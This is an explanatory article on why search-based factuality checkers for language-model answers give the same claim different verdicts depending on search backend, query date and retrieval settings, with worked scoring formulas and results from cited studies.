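# Why search-based fact-checkers give the same claim different verdicts: search backends, query dates and retrieval settings

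## How a search-based factuality check reaches a verdict

An automated factuality checker is a program that estimates how much of a text is correct. Researchers built these programs to check long answers from large language models, which often mix true and false statements and are slow to check by hand. In most checkers, a language model first breaks the answer into atomic claims, which are short statements that a reader could check one at a time. A search then finds evidence for each claim, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the evidence supports it. The answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported. Developers use these scores to compare models and sometimes to train them.

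The same claim can get different verdicts depending on which pages a checker reads. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give an example from a machine-written biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, which includes the atomic claim "The Devil's Advocate was directed by Taylor Hackford". FActScore, an early checker that looks at a single Wikipedia page, compares this claim with Flaherty's page, finds no support and rejects it. A checker that reaches the film's own Wikipedia page accepts the claim because that page supports it.

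The example is not unusual. Zhao and colleagues asked annotators with full internet access to judge 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's verdicts matched the annotators' majority vote on 70% of the claims, and those of SAFE, which searches Google, matched on 84%. A third checker, which searches Wikipedia first and sends only the unsupported claims on to Google, reached 89%. The gaps don't come from search alone, because the programs differ in other ways too (SAFE also rewrites vague claims before it searches). But Zhao and colleagues attribute FActScore's low figure mainly to the pages it doesn't search.

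### From an answer to a verdict

The checker VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) shows each step clearly. It is still in use. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) used it to score five training methods.

VeriScore first extracts claims from the answer one sentence at a time. It gives a model each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after it, plus the user's question if there was one, so that the model can replace "he" or "the film" with a name. The model keeps only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with any details of time and place needed to identify it. It extracts nothing from opinions, advice or fiction. In one example from the extraction prompt, a sentence about the sweet potato's large, starchy, sweet-tasting, tuberous roots and their use as a vegetable becomes five claims.

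VeriScore then sends the claim, word for word, as a query to Google through Serper, a commercial service that returns Google results to programs. It keeps the title, link and snippet (the short extract that a search engine shows under a link) from at most ten results, and never opens the pages themselves.

The judge then reads the claim and this list, and is instructed to consider whether each link leads to a trustworthy source. It should answer "supported" if the results support every part of the claim and contradict none of it. It should answer "contradicted" if some result contradicts a part of the claim and no result supports that part. In all other cases it should answer "inconclusive", because nothing in the list bears on some part of the claim, the results conflict, or it is unclear whom or what the claim concerns.

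Ten search results can look relevant without containing enough evidence to settle a claim. Song and colleagues print the full list of results for the claim that Stanford University's Persuasive Technology Lab intended to create positive behavior change. Most of the results concern Stanford's Behavior Design Lab or its founder, B.J. Fogg. Only the seventh names the Persuasive Technology Lab, and its snippet cuts off as it begins to describe the lab's research aims. All three human annotators who read the list chose "inconclusive".

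The checker searches for each claim in an answer separately. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) count 23 claims in an average answer of 14 sentences, so checking that answer takes 23 Google searches and 23 calls to the judge. Other checkers differ at every step. FactSearch (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) writes two queries for each claim and sends them to five search engines through SearXNG, a program that pools results and can run on a user's own machine. FactSearch's judge has only two labels, factual and not factual.

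### The verdict as a function of the evidence

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use a compact notation for the last step:

V = J(c, E)

Here c is the claim, E is the evidence packet (the exact text that the judge reads), J is the judge and V is the verdict. The packet depends on the search backend (the search service or document collection that supplies the evidence), the date of the search, the wording of the query, the retrieval depth k (the number of results kept for each query) and the rules for shortening the text. In VeriScore, the query is the claim, k is at most ten, and the text is limited to what Google includes in its snippets. The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested gives its judge up to eight passages of at most 2,400 characters each, with a total limit of 16,000 characters.

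The formula doesn't include the facts themselves, which can affect the verdict only through E or through what the judge retained from its training. If the search misses the decisive passage, a judge that relies only on E cannot make up for it, and a better search won't help when the judge misreads a passage that E already contains. A flip is a change of verdict on an unchanged claim c. If the judge is also unchanged, a flip means that either E changed or the judge produced a different output from the same input, as language models sometimes do.

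Much of what determines E is outside the researcher's control. Fang and Mackenzie point out that commercial search results can vary with time, location, rate limits and the version of the service's interface, so they call retrieval a "hidden confounding factor" in factuality evaluation.

In a system like VeriScore, c is both the claim being checked and the search query, so its wording affects both what is checked and which pages the search returns. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, illustrate this with an invented podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulation. If the extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations", the search may return pages about Smith's opposition to rules on healthcare or AI, leading the checker to reject a claim that came from an accurate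 sentence. A version that mentioned the podcast might have led to other pages and the opposite verdict.

To isolate the effect of search, a researcher therefore has to extract the claims once and reuse the same list. Running the whole checker again can change the list. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

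### Why "supported" does not mean "true"

A verdict of "supported" means that the pages the search retrieved support the claim. The check can therefore support a false claim because web pages repeat the mistake, or fail to support a true one because the search returned the wrong pages.

Song and colleagues had annotators judge 320 claims from model answers against VeriScore's search results. They labelled 176 claims (55%) supported, 9 (2.8%) contradicted and 135 (42.2%) inconclusive. In 128 of the inconclusive cases, the results neither supported nor contradicted some part of the claim, and in the other 7, the results conflicted with each other. All three annotators labelled the same 50 claims and agreed unanimously on 82% of them.

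Because outright contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into a single label, "unsupported", for all their later experiments. This makes scoring easier, but readers can no longer tell from the label whether a claim was contradicted or the search was inconclusive. The search found clear evidence against only 9 of the 144 claims in the merged class, and for nearly all the rest it failed to settle the matter.

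If a search returns the page about *The Devil's Advocate*, the judge accepts the claim that Hackford directed it and would reject a false version naming somebody else. If the search misses that page and returns nothing else about the director, the judge calls the true claim inconclusive. The merged label turns this into "unsupported", so the true claim counts the same in the final score as the false version. Missed pages mainly make rejections less reliable. In a human audit by Amatya and colleagues, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

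Song and colleagues checked 15 randomly chosen inconclusive claims by hand and found only one to be supported. That claim was "Google Angular supports dependency injection", and confirming it required opening the full web page, because the search snippets had not mentioned that Google maintains Angular, a software framework. Two other claims were too vague to verify. Further Google searches on the remaining 12 produced weak evidence against one and nothing decisive on the rest. The sample is small, but it suggests that an ordinary web search cannot settle a good part of the inconclusive claims either way, so there is no more reason to count those claims as errors than as true.

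### From verdicts to scores

Let |C| be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that the checker labels supported. Factual precision is the supported share:

P = S / |C|

Precision alone would favor an answer that made one safe claim and stopped. VeriScore therefore also uses a recall term, R = min(1, S / K), where K is a target number of claims. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per answer, taken over all the models they compare on a given kind of task. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

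F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

If an answer has 20 claims, 15 of them supported, and K is 25, precision is 15/20 = 0.75, recall is 15/25 = 0.60, and F1@K is 0.67. If a second search misses the pages that support three of those claims, S falls to 12, precision to 0.60, recall to 0.48 and F1@K to 0.53, even though the answer is the same. As long as S does not exceed K, the formula simplifies to 2S / (|C| + K), so each supported verdict lost in this example lowers F1@K by 2/45, or about 0.044.

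The original VeriScore paper describes S as the number of supported claims but mistakenly prints a factor of 1/|C| in front of the sum. Taken literally, that would make S a share already, and dividing by |C| again would give the answer above a precision of 0.0375. S makes more sense as a plain count, which is how Rajendhran and colleagues define it in their faster version of the metric. However, they calculate recall by dividing the total number of claims, supported or not, by K. In the first case above, this gives a recall of 20/25 = 0.80 instead of 0.60 and an F1@K of 0.77, so scores from the two formulas are not interchangeable.

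### Comparing two backends

Equal scores do not imply equal verdicts. Imagine 100 claims that a checker verifies twice, with the same judge but with search backend A the first time and backend B the second:

| | B: supported | B: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A: not supported | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The check marks 80 of the 100 claims as supported with each backend, so factual precision is 0.80 both times. Yet 20 claims receive different verdicts with the two backends. The flip rate, the share of claims whose verdict differs between two conditions, is therefore 20%, and agreement is 80%.

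Agreement of 80% sounds better than it is, because two backends that both support most claims will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If A and B each supported 80% of claims independently of one another, they would both say "supported" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of claims and both say "not supported" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, which makes 68% agreement by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible beyond chance:

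κ = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For comparison, the three annotators who read identical search results for Song and colleagues reached 0.73 on Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for more than two raters.

The totals in the table could be the same with no flips at all or with 40. Published results often give only totals. Metropolitansky and Larson ran the same claims through a Google set-up and a Bing set-up and measured how often a claim passed their test for missing context, which is mainly based on whether adding the context would change the verdict. For claims from their own extractor, the share was 80.6% with Google and 80.5% with Bing. The similar averages are reassuring, but we can't tell from them alone how many individual claims came out differently.

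Flips change a score only when more go one way than the other. In the table, 10 verdicts change in each direction, so they cancel. If all 20 flips instead went from supported under A to not supported under B, B would support only 60 claims. The flip rate would still be 20%, but precision would drop by 20 points. Kappa would rise to 0.55, so a higher kappa doesn't guarantee closer scores.

Random flips in both directions matter less as the number of claims grows. If they are independent and balanced, the typical gap between the two scores is roughly √(flip rate / number of claims). At a flip rate of 20%, that is about 4.5 percentage points for 100 claims and 0.45 points for 10,000. Real scores will usually settle more slowly, since claims from one answer tend to depend on the same pages. A steady bias does not shrink as claims are added. For example, FActScore relies on a single Wikipedia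 page, so it misses the support on other pages every time it runs. Scoring another thousand biographies would measure the resulting shortfall more precisely but would not reduce it.

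## Different search backends return different evidence

Every search backend limits the evidence a judge receives, and FActScore's reliance on a single page is an extreme case. The judge receives only pages that the backend holds and ranks highly enough to return, and usually only an extract of each. Backends differ in which pages they hold, how they rank them and what they extract.

### Why services return different pages

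A web search service answers queries from an index, its stored copy of pages its software has visited, so no query will find a page that is missing from the index. Site owners can also withhold pages from some uses. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent thousands of queries to both ordinary Google search and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model that can search Google before it answers. Ordinary search returned pages from 21 popular publishers, including Reuters, the BBC and Nature, for at least 20 queries each, but Gemini never cited any of them. All 21 block Google-Extended, a crawler label that sites can block to keep Gemini from using their content. A checker that took its evidence from Gemini's citations would miss these publishers, while one that used Serper, which also searches Google, could find them.

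Services also rank pages differently. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed chat logs donated by users of four chatbots. ChatGPT's search engine returned an average of 14 links per query, Claude's and Grok's about 9, and DeepSeek's about 5. Reddit and YouTube dominated ChatGPT's and Grok's results but were absent from Claude's. Part of this may be because people ask the four chatbots about different things, but Amani and colleagues also found large differences when they sent the same 1,000 prompts to models from all four companies. Each model still wrote its own search queries, so the comparison doesn't isolate ranking.

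A program can usually tell a search service which country and language it wants results for, and the service applies a default if the program doesn't. *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) lists the settings used for three search services. Selvam and Ghosh asked Brave for US results in English with a moderate safe-search filter, and Firecrawl for US results. They list no country or language for Tavily.

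Search backends also differ in how much text they return. Brave can add further extracts from a page to its usual snippet. In Selvam and Ghosh's test, search results averaged about 9,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per question from Brave, 5,900 from Tavily and 3,000 from Firecrawl.

Some services also write their own text. *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) compares three services on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. The same AI system solved 57.0% of the tasks with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. Brave's snippets came straight from the pages, while Exa and Tavily supplied summaries by a language model. Tavily also added a short answer to each query, which a model wrote from all the results, and the paper gives this as a main reason for Tavily's lead. A judge that read such an answer would be relying partly on another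 model's reading of the evidence. Selvam and Ghosh switched this feature off, and in their test Tavily did no better than Brave. The two tests used different models and questions, so the setting may not explain the different outcomes, but it could affect results, and a paper that says only "we used Tavily" leaves it out.

One response is to test every model with the same search tool. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark of factual accuracy, uses Brave for all models because performance depends heavily on the search tool. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it can't show whether they would rank the same way with another tool.

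### How much the results overlap

Grossman and colleagues measured how similar two lists of search results are with rank-biased overlap (RBO). This measure compares the top result of each list, then the top two, then the top three and so on, and takes a weighted average:

RBO = (1 − p) × (A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

Here A_d is the number of links that appear in the top d of both lists, divided by d. The constant p lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights shrink. Grossman and colleagues use p = 0.9. Identical lists score 1, and lists with no link in common score 0. Agreement near the top counts most. Two long lists that share only their first result score about 0.26, while two that share only their tenth score about 0.02.

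Across 100 queries, Google and Bing results had an average rank-biased overlap (RBO) of 0.14, which is lower than the score for two lists that have only their top result in common.

Google's results also varied between runs, but far less. Two simultaneous runs of the same queries from the same location and type of device had an RBO of 0.86. The RBO was 0.81 for two desktop runs from different cities, and 0.79 for a mobile and a desktop run in the same city. Any comparison of two backends therefore needs a repeat run on one of them, because some of the difference would appear even if the backend stayed the same.

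Many checkers get Google results through Serper or SerpAPI instead of Google's own interface. This seems to matter little for ordinary search. Grossman and colleagues compared SerpAPI's results with those in a signed-in Chrome browser and found an RBO of 0.79, close to the 0.81 between two SerpAPI runs. *ShoppingComp* (2025), a benchmark of shopping questions, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in Google search and with a tool based on SerpAPI. The F1 scores were 14.8 and 15.2, each with a margin of error of more than 2 points, and the paper concludes that the choice of search interface does not distort its results. However, both tools use Google results, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of switching to Bing or Brave.

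The overlap figures may also not hold for atomic claims, because the 100 queries came from a set of everyday searches, some of them for products or nearby services. Different pages can also contain the same fact. If Google returns an actor's Wikipedia page and Bing returns a film database, both may confirm who directed the film. An RBO of 0.14 means the judge will usually read different pages, but we would need to compare verdicts to find out how often that changes the outcome.

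### The same claims through Google and Bing

Metropolitansky and Larson come closest to supplying those verdicts. They tested 49,791 claims from four extraction methods for missing context, using Google and Bing set-ups that gave nearly equal averages.

The Google set-up copies the search routine of SAFE. A language model writes a query for the claim, looks at the results and refines the query until it has written five. The top three results for each query go into the evidence packet, which can hold up to 15 snippets. SAFE's instructions often led the model to put phrases in quotation marks, which demand an exact match. Metropolitansky and Larson removed the marks because these queries often returned nothing. In the Bing set-up, which follows another earlier checker, the model writes one query and the packet holds the top three results. The Google results came from Serper, and the Bing results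 came from an official Microsoft interface that has since closed. GPT-4o judged the claims in both set-ups, with the same instructions.

Metropolitansky and Larson don't state how many claims each set-up supported, but we can work it out from their results. For each claim C, they had a model write a fuller version, C_max, that spells out any missing context. They searched for the two versions separately, which produced two evidence packets, E_C and E_max. They then sorted the claims into seven types. Type 1 contains claims that already had full context, so that C and C_max were the same, and the results give no verdict for these. The other types depend on what the judge decided. The last two columns show the share of claims from Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's own extractor, in each type:

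| Type | E_C supports C | E_max supports C_max | E_C supports C_max | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | 7.9% | 7.0% |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 5 | yes | no | no | 6.5% | 7.5% |
| 6 | no | yes | not tested | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 7 | no | no | not tested | 10.8% | 10.4% |

The judge skipped the third check for types 6 and 7 because evidence that fails to support C cannot support the more detailed C_max. Types 2 to 5 therefore contain the claims that the judge found supported. With Google, types 2 to 5 make up 67.8% of all claims and types 2 to 7 make up 83.6%, so the supported share is 67.8/83.6 = 81.1%. With Bing, it is 68.4/83.8 = 81.6%. For the other extraction methods, the shares with Google and Bing are 80.4% and 80.5% for DnD, 81.9% and 82.3% for SAFE, and 83.5% and 85.3% for VeriScore.

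Bing supported slightly more claims than Google did, with a fifth as many search results. The extra Google queries may have added little, or Bing's results may have been better for these claims. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it changed both the backend and the number of queries.

Metropolitansky and Larson don't report agreement claim by claim, but their totals limit how many verdicts could differ between the two set-ups. With Bing, 81.6% of claims were supported, compared with 81.1% with the other set-up. The verdicts could differ on as few as 0.5% of claims, if every claim whose verdict changed was supported only with Bing, or on as many as 37%, if every claim not supported with one set-up was supported with the other.

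The table does contain a flip rate for a smaller change of evidence. In types 2 to 5, the judge assessed the fuller claim, C_max, twice with the same backend, once using the packet from its own search and once using the packet from the search for the shorter claim. The two verdicts differ in types 3 and 4, which make up 13.7 of the 67.8 points with Google and 13.2 of the 68.4 points with Bing, so about 20% of these claims flipped with Google and 19% with Bing. Yet the overall share of supported claims hardly changed. With Bing, the judge supported 78.8% of the fuller claims using one packet and 80.0% using the other.

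This comparison excludes claims if the search for their shorter version found no support, and that search can easily miss details that only the fuller version mentions. Even so, a new query on the same service changed about a fifth of the verdicts. Switching between Google and Bing, whose results overlap little, would probably not change far fewer.

### Three services, one agent

Selvam and Ghosh changed only the search service. They tested an agent, a language model that decides when to search and which pages to open, on 100 questions from SealQA-Hard. This benchmark contains questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results. The agent used GPT-5.4 with the same instructions throughout, and the same software fetched every page it opened. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, labelled whether each search result supported or contradicted the correct answer. One author checked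 180 of these labels and agreed with 94% of the clear cases.

| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with support before the agent opened a page | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with support only on an opened page | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| Questions with a contradicting snippet | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| Snippet results that support the correct answer | 97 | 31 | 27 |
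| Snippet results that contradict it | 89 | 58 | 70 |

Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl led to almost the same number of correct answers, but they returned different evidence. Before the agent opened any page, Brave's results contained enough to answer 30 questions, compared with 16 each for Tavily and Firecrawl. The 95% interval for Brave's lead of 14 questions is 4 to 24 against Tavily and 6 to 22 against Firecrawl. VeriScore searches once per claim and reads only snippets, so the agent's first search is the closest match to what VeriScore's judge would see. That search found support for 24 questions with Brave, 12 with Tavily and 9 with Firecrawl.

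Part of Brave's lead may come from the larger amount of text it returns. Per 1,000 tokens of search results, Firecrawl supported more questions than Brave (0.053 against 0.033). Selvam and Ghosh did not compare the backends on equal amounts of text, so their data cannot establish whether Brave finds better pages or shows more of each.

More text also brings more contradictions. Brave returned the most snippets that contradicted the correct answer, but even more of its snippets supported that answer. With Firecrawl, contradicting snippets outnumbered supporting ones by 2.6 to 1. In one example, an agent using Brave was asked about the singer Blake Shelton's winning television seasons from 2015 to 2023. One snippet listed the five relevant seasons, but others nearby gave his lifetime total of nine, and the agent answered nine. A fact-checking judge with the same snippets could make the same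 mistake, or it could treat the results as conflicting and label a true claim inconclusive.

Unlike Metropolitansky and Larson, Selvam and Ghosh report how the outcomes overlap. Of the 100 questions, the agent answered 10 correctly with all three services, 12 with exactly two, 22 with exactly one and 56 with none, so the outcome differed between services on 34. On average, two services gave different outcomes on about 23 questions, although their totals of correct answers differed by at most one. Cohen's kappa, calculated from these averages, is about 0.40.

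At least one service led to a correct answer on 44 questions, compared with 26 for the best single service. The 44 is an upper limit, since a real system would not know which answer to trust. The 18 extra questions also can't all be attributed to the choice of service, because search results and model output vary between runs. Selvam and Ghosh ran each service only once, and three runs with Brave alone would probably also have covered more than 25 questions. They ran the services one after another on 17 May 2026, first Brave, then Tavily, then Firecrawl, over a little more than two hours. The time between runs probably changed few results, but repeating the Brave run would have shown how many of the 34 differences arise without any change of service.

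### Wikipedia or the whole web

The backend can also change from a single collection to the open web. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *FACTREASONER*, stored evidence from Wikipedia and from Google for the same atomic claims, taken from 157 biographies by ChatGPT. They then gave both sets to several judges. These are the results with Llama 3.1 70B as the underlying model:

| Judging method | Precision with Wikipedia | Precision with Google |
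|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| VeriScore's instructions | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| FactReasoner | 0.60 | 0.77 |

FactReasoner, Marinescu and colleagues' own method, compares each claim with the evidence retrieved for every claim in the answer and combines the results into a probability. The row shows the version that ignores relationships between pieces of evidence. The fuller version scores the same here.

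Marinescu and colleagues report only averages, but with VeriScore's instructions, the supported share rises by 34 points when Google replaces Wikipedia, so at least 34% of the claims in an average biography must have changed verdict. Nearly all of the net change came from claims that the judge had left undecided, which fell from an average of 18 to 6 per biography, while contradicted claims rose only from 0 to 1. The number of search results per claim also rose from three to five, so the change of source may not explain the whole gap.

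Finding support for more claims did not always make the scores more accurate. Human annotators put the true precision at 0.62. Using Google cut the average error from 0.27 to 0.13 with VeriScore's instructions, but raised it from 0.11 to 0.16 with FactReasoner, because the method then accepted too many claims. Marinescu and colleagues blame noisier evidence from Google, which can seem to support claims that it doesn't. Some of the extra claims may also be true, with online support that the annotators did not see.

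The gap was wider on questions from a Reddit history forum, whose topics Wikipedia covered less well. FactReasoner's precision on these questions was 0.45 with Wikipedia and 0.76 with Google.

*The Choice of Knowledge Base in Automated Claim Checking* (Stammbach, Zhang and Ash, 2021) tested the same checker with several document collections. Given the claim "Global warming is driving polar bears toward extinction", the checker found sentences in Wikipedia about habitat loss and endangered bees and answered "not enough info". In a collection of scientific abstracts, it found a prediction that polar bears would largely disappear from the southern parts of their range and answered "supported". Across all the datasets, most of the checker's mistakes came from failing to find the evidence, and it seldom confused true claims with false ones.

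No source was best for every type of claim. On claims based on real search queries, the checker's accuracy was 61% with Google and 38% with Wikipedia. On scientific claims, it was 60% with the abstracts and 50% with Google, and on climate claims Google was the worst of the four sources. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) similarly found that PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, worked better for specialized medical claims, and Wikipedia for everyday health questions.

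Stammbach and colleagues found that searching all the sources together worked about as well as searching the best single one, and sometimes worse. In one case, the checker correctly rejected a claim about stem cells and infection risk when it had only the abstracts, one of which reported the opposite result. When it had all the sources, passages from Google displaced that abstract from the five sentences given to the judge, and the verdict became "not enough info". The checker is old, but any system that limits how much evidence its judge receives can lose a decisive passage in this way.

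### The missing count of flips

A limited literature search found no study that gives the same atomic claims to two web search services, keeps the judge and the other retrieval settings fixed, and reports how many verdicts change. The closest study, *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026), checks the same claims against Wikipedia, PubMed and Google. It groups the claims by whether all three sources, two or none lead to the same verdict, and finds the judge is most confident when all three agree. It does not report how many claims fall into each group.

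Marinescu and colleagues have already stored evidence from Wikipedia and Google for the same claims, so comparing the verdicts claim by claim would show how often they differ between the two backends without requiring new searches.

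## The date of the query

Two runs of the same checker, with the same search backend and settings, can disagree because they ran on different days. Between runs, the fact may have changed, someone may have edited or removed a page, the search engine's index or ranking may have changed, or the search provider may have changed what programs can get from its service. The change in verdict looks the same in each case, but a good checker should change its verdict for only some of these reasons.

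### Four causes of a changed verdict

Facts about the present go out of date. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the correct answers to financial questions from day to day. The latest trading volume of one Hong Kong stock was 372,000 shares on 14 September 2026 and 50,000 a day later. Suppose a model's answer of 14 September includes the claim "the latest trading volume is 372,000 shares". The next day, a checker that tells readers what is true now should reject the claim, but one that grades the model should still accept it, because it was right when the model gave it. The verdicts differ only because the claim doesn't name the trading day. VeriScore's extractor tries to include such details, but it can only use what the answer or the question contains.

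Pages can also move or disappear while the fact stays the same. *Still Fresh?* (Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues, 2026) compared the files of ten software projects in October 2024 and October 2025. In 2024 the files of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, included a component that loads web pages. By 2025 the component had moved to a competing project, LlamaIndex. A checker would be wrong to reject a claim about how the component works only because the old page has gone. If an editor had instead corrected a mistake on the page, the checker should follow the correction.

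A change in search rankings can remove a page from a checker's results even if the page itself stays the same. Google's *August 2025 spam update* (2025) records a ranking update that rolled out from 26 August to 22 September. If such an update moves the only supporting page from tenth place to eleventh, a checker that reads ten results will miss it, and its verdict on a true claim will wrongly change from supported to inconclusive. An update can also bring up better evidence, in which case the earlier verdict was the mistaken one.

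Finally, the search service can change. In September 2025, Google stopped honoring a setting that put 100 results on one page. Until somebody rewrote its requests, a checker that relied on this setting would have received a shorter list for every claim, which could have changed its verdicts for reasons unrelated to the claims.

It can be hard to tell whether a checker was right to change its verdict. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *CAAFC*, gave three language models fresh evidence from Google for claims in older fact-checking datasets, then examined the claims on which all three models agreed on a verdict that differed from the stored label. They attribute this disagreement to outdated evidence for 57 of the 500 test claims in one dataset, 73 of 733 in another and 245 of 5,000 in a third.

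One of these claims is that the US Surgeon General once said masks don't protect ordinary people from the coronavirus. The dataset labels it true, based on evidence from 2020. The fresh evidence included a 2021 article reporting that officials discouraged the public from wearing masks in early 2020, later reversed the advice, and explained that they had wanted to save masks for health workers. With this evidence, all three models called the claim false. But the claim is about what the Surgeon General said earlier, so the later reversal doesn't make it false. The new evidence may leave some doubt about the exact words, which would justify "inconclusive", but it doesn't contradict the claim. Three annotators who compared the old and new evidence for 100 of the disputed cases largely agreed that the new evidence was better, but this case shows that a model can still draw the wrong conclusion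 from better evidence.

### How quickly verdicts go out of date

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EverydayBench*, measured how a delay affects the grading of unchanged outputs. Their benchmark gives AI agents 77 everyday tasks, such as choosing a bag under $75 or finding a studio to rent, and the agents cite web pages for their claims. The system opens the cited pages at grading time, and a judge, GPT-5.4, checks the claims against them. The judge then uses these findings to score each part of the output from 1 to 5, and the task score is the weighted average of the part scores.

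Huang and colleagues graded the same set of outputs for all 77 tasks three times. The mean score fell from 68.98% soon after the agent had finished to 63.01% after 20 days and 61.42% after 30 days. Since the outputs didn't change, the 7.56-point drop must come from the web or the judge.

The judge's scores varied far less than that. When Huang and colleagues graded another run of the 77 tasks five times, with the evidence held fixed, the mean ranged from 85.52% to 86.26%. That spread of 0.74 points is about an eighth of the drop over the first 20 days. The outputs in this run were different from those in the date test and scored much higher, so the judge may have been a little less consistent in the date test. But the judge alone is unlikely to have caused a drop of 6 to 8 points.

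We would also expect a drop because the agents took their claims from pages as they stood on the first day. Later edits could easily break the match between a claim and its page but would seldom create one. Claims that a model writes from memory aren't taken from pages in this way, so changes on the web could shift their verdicts in either direction.

The size of the drop shouldn't be generalized to ordinary fact-checking, because many of the claims concern prices, review counts or available dates, which change much faster than facts such as who directed a film. The judge also reads only the page that the agent cited, whereas a checker like VeriScore searches again and may find the same information elsewhere. The score covers the usefulness of the whole output as well as its factual support, so a drop of 7.56 points doesn't mean that 7.56% of claims changed verdict. The mean also doesn't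 distinguish prices that changed from pages that were no longer available.

Huang and colleagues then had three agents repeat the tasks 30 days after their first attempt, and graded each attempt promptly. The new runs showed no systematic decline, and the three agents kept the same order by average score. On individual tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) held. The other 43 can't all be attributed to changes on the web, because the agents' outputs also vary from run to run. Grading old outputs from one model alongside new outputs from another can distort a comparison. On tasks like these, a month's difference in age could lower the first model's score by more than 7 points.

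Kuissi and colleagues found much slower decay when the search could return new pages. They took 640 key facts from the answers to 203 programming questions and looked for support in the ten projects' files from each year. LangChain's collection shrank by two thirds, and its share of the supporting documents fell from 51% to 25%, yet 639 of the 640 facts still had support somewhere in the 2025 files.

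That figure is close to a best case, because Kuissi and colleagues combined four search methods and used the known answers, which a fact-checker doesn't have, to help find the evidence. With a simple keyword search and no such help, the share of key facts covered by the top 20 results fell from 57.6% to 48.9%. With one of the best models for matching text by meaning, it fell only from 87.7% to 86.8%. The effect of moved pages therefore depends on how well the checker searches.

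### Stable totals and unstable verdicts

Financial data change much faster. LiveSearch stores each question with a short program that fetches the correct answer from a professional data service, so the answer is updated every day while the wording stays fixed. Of 109 questions that had an answer on each day from 14 to 16 September 2026, 76 (70%) had a correct answer that changed at least once. The answers to all 18 questions about US share data changed, while interest rates hardly moved.

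Wang and colleagues also tested how long a copied answer stays valid, which comes close to checking the same claim on different days. They resubmitted each day's correct answers the next day, with some tolerance for rounding. Of the 109 answers, 66 failed the first time and 68 the second. Four of the answers from 14 September failed on the 15th but passed on the 16th. In one case, a share's price change went from −0.01 to 0.01 Hong Kong dollars and back to −0.01. Comparing only the first and third days would not have shown that the answer had changed.

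The date can matter even when everyone agrees to use the "latest" figure. For shares that seldom trade, the benchmark uses the last day with a trade. Some AI agents instead reported the zero volume that public pages showed for the current day. A judge relying on a page with a newer date could make the same mistake and reject a correct claim.

Wang and colleagues next compared how three models with web search did on 85 of the questions on 14 and 16 September. On each day they graded the models against that day's correct values:

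| Model | Correct on 14 September | Correct on 16 September | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 57 | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | 60 | 57 | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 59 | 57 | 12 | 10 | 22 |

DeepSeek's total stayed the same because its 11 gains and 11 losses cancel, yet its verdict changed on 22 questions, or 26% of them.

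Some of these changes occurred even though the facts stayed the same. The models searched again and wrote new answers on the second date, so the claims could differ. For 29 of the questions, the correct value was the same on both dates. DeepSeek went from right to wrong on 6 of these, GLM on 5 and Kimi on 3, and none of the three models went from wrong to right. With one run per date, we can't tell whether this was chance or a real difference in what the models found.

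### Searching as of an earlier date

A researcher who wants to grade an old answer by what was known at the time can restrict the search to older pages. Google, for example, accepts a "before:" filter with a date. The filter relies on the date attached to a page, but the text may be newer. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested how often newer information gets through. They took 393 questions with known outcomes from a forecasting website and searched for pages dated before the day each question opened. They collected about 100 pages per question and had a language model check them for later information.

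With Google's date filter, 33% of the pages contained information from after the cutoff. At least one page revealed something important for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's date filter, those shares of questions were 81% and 55%. The model used to detect leaks matched human labels on 76% of 134 sampled pages, and most of its errors were one step on the severity scale. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly common. A checker that reads only ten results per claim would also encounter fewer leaks than a search that collects 100 pages.

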